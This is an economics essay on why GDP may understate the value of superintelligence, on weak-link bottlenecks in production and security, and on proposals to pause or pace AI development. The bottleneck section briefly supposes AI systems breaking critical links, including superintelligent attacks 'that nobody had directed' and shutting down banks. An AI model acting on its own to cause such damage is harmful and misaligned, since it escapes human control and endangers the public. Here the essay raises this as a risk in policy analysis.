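Output is a poor measure of much of what people hope for from superintelligence. A cheap pill that gave every retired person five more healthy years would be one of the greatest inventions in history, but it would add little to GDP beyond its own price. It would also slightly lower GDP per person, because output would be divided among more retired people.

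The value of past gains in health suggests how large the omission can be. Charles Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, recalls that William Nordhaus asked friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. Incomes had risen about sevenfold over the century, and life expectancy had risen from under 50 to 77 years. Nordhaus concluded, partly from their answers, that the two changes were about equally valuable. Murphy and Topel, in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated that longer lives after 1970 added about $3.2 trillion a year to American national wealth, or about half of GDP.

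New goods cause a similar problem. Trammell and Jones (2026) argue in *When GDP Misleads* that more of the same goods eventually stops making people better off, so long-run progress comes mainly from new and better ones. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Faster, Please!) repeats their example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today.

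Trammell and Jones use a version of Baumol's cost disease to show that GDP can be higher in a world where people are worse off. In their example, productivity grows by 5% a year in food and 1% a year in string quartets. If nobody ever invents the quartet, GDP grows by 5% a year forever. If somebody does, people who already have plenty of food spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. GDP eventually becomes far higher in the world without music, even though people are better off with it.

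They propose to measure well-being through the value of a statistical life instead. People will pay more to avoid death if their lives get better, but also if an extra dollar means less to them. Interest rates help to separate the two. If people could earn high interest and still choose to spend now, they presumably expect an extra dollar to mean less to them later. The resulting formula is

growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

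where ρ measures people's impatience and i is the interest rate. Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. With ρ at 1% and i at 4.7%, well-being grew by 2.3% a year, which makes it about seven times as high at the end as at the start. Another version of the calculation gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which looks only at how much people consume, gives roughly a doubling.

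Trammell and Jones's argument that GDP leaves out a lot is more convincing than their estimate of how much, which is very uncertain. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the version with the sevenfold rise, they find that well-being fell by 0.5% a year after 1980, or about 20% in all. That is hard to believe, because Americans gained about five years of life expectancy over the same period.

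GDP can understate the value of capable AI too, so correcting for this doesn't necessarily make superintelligence look better by comparison. The correction matters most if capable AI mainly makes existing goods cheaper while superintelligence invents new ones, such as cures for diseases. GDP might then be only slightly higher with superintelligence, or even lower, although people lived decades longer. If capable AI can find the same cures, both are worth more than GDP suggests, but the difference between them may still be small.

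### One broken link

Bottlenecks limit how much good a powerful system can do, but Charles Jones argues that they may increase the harm it can do. When a process depends on every part working, improving one part achieves little, but breaking one can be enough to stop the process. He worries that somebody could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This weak-link theory is also called the O-ring theory, after an example that Conversable Economist retells. In 1986, cold weather made some of the rubber seals, or O-rings, on the space shuttle Challenger brittle, and their failure destroyed the shuttle.

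In the economists' production function, a large increase in one task raises output far less than an equally large cut lowers it. Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks and σ = 0.5. If machines produce 100 times as much of one task, total output rises by 1%. If a saboteur cuts that task to a hundredth of its usual amount, output falls by half. At σ = 0.3, where bottlenecks are stronger, the gain shrinks to 0.4% and the loss grows to 93%.

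Computer security has the same asymmetry. interest.co.nz points out that a hacker needs only one flaw, while even Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws, probably can't find them all. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws and its defenders fix 99% of them. An attacker with a 10% chance of spotting each of the remaining ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the defenders fix 99.9%, the attacker's chance drops to 10%. Better AI can help defenders a great deal, but they have to install every fix, and institutions respond much more slowly than an attacker can strike.

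Bottlenecks can also protect people. An attack with a virus takes many steps, several in a laboratory, and fails if any one of them fails. Economies also recover from broken links, because firms find other suppliers and repair what they can. Jones's asymmetry is therefore strongest for attacks that need only a computer and for damage that nobody can undo, such as mass deaths.

The asymmetry is a reason to worry about capable AI as well as superintelligence. Capable AI can already break links, and limiting superintelligence would not remove that danger. Superintelligence would add attacks on weaknesses that nobody else had noticed, and perhaps attacks that nobody had directed. Its extra benefit could therefore be small in some fields while its extra danger was large.

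### Proposals to stop or slow down

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement begins by saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, which implies that much of the benefit doesn't require superintelligence, though the statement doesn't mention bottlenecks.

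Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, makes that case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to build what he calls Tool AI instead, which he expects to deliver most of what people want from the technology. His limit is stricter than a ban on superintelligence, because it would also exclude a capable AI that works by itself across many fields. Excluding such AI could slow progress considerably. If people had to direct so much of the work that machines took over only half of the human research tasks instead of 90%, a century of progress with capable AI would take 24 years instead of seven. Much of the delay under his proposal would then come from restricting capable AI, and it would occur even if superintelligence added nothing.

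Amodei asks for much less in his September 2026 essay. He wants companies to slow down so that safety research can keep up. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His argument holds even if superintelligence would be useful, as long as a short delay reduces the risk by enough to justify it.

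On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, lists Amodei's reasons as the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, the great benefits of AI, and people's ability to build it safely. Lifland replies that very low risk would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential without really arguing for it. The complaint matters here because AI's great benefits count against limiting superintelligence only if capable AI could not provide them.

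Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly weak. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver should stop, whereas Amodei would slow to about 85. Six waiting periods would add up to 84 days, far short of an extra year or two. Amodei calls the promise a small first step.

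Some economists think bottlenecks will slow AI down even without an agreement to do so. According to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality and the existential risks from AI. Charles Jones likewise urges people to use those years to prepare, and suggests that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion on safety. But by his own argument about broken links, the dangers may come before explosive growth, because an AI system might be able to shut down the world's banks while the economy is still growing at 2%.

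Governments have objected to Amodei's proposal mainly because of rivalry. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A government that believed superintelligence added little to capable AI would have less reason to race for it. But it might race anyway, because even a small advantage can decide a war, and superintelligence could provide one while adding almost nothing to ordinary prosperity.
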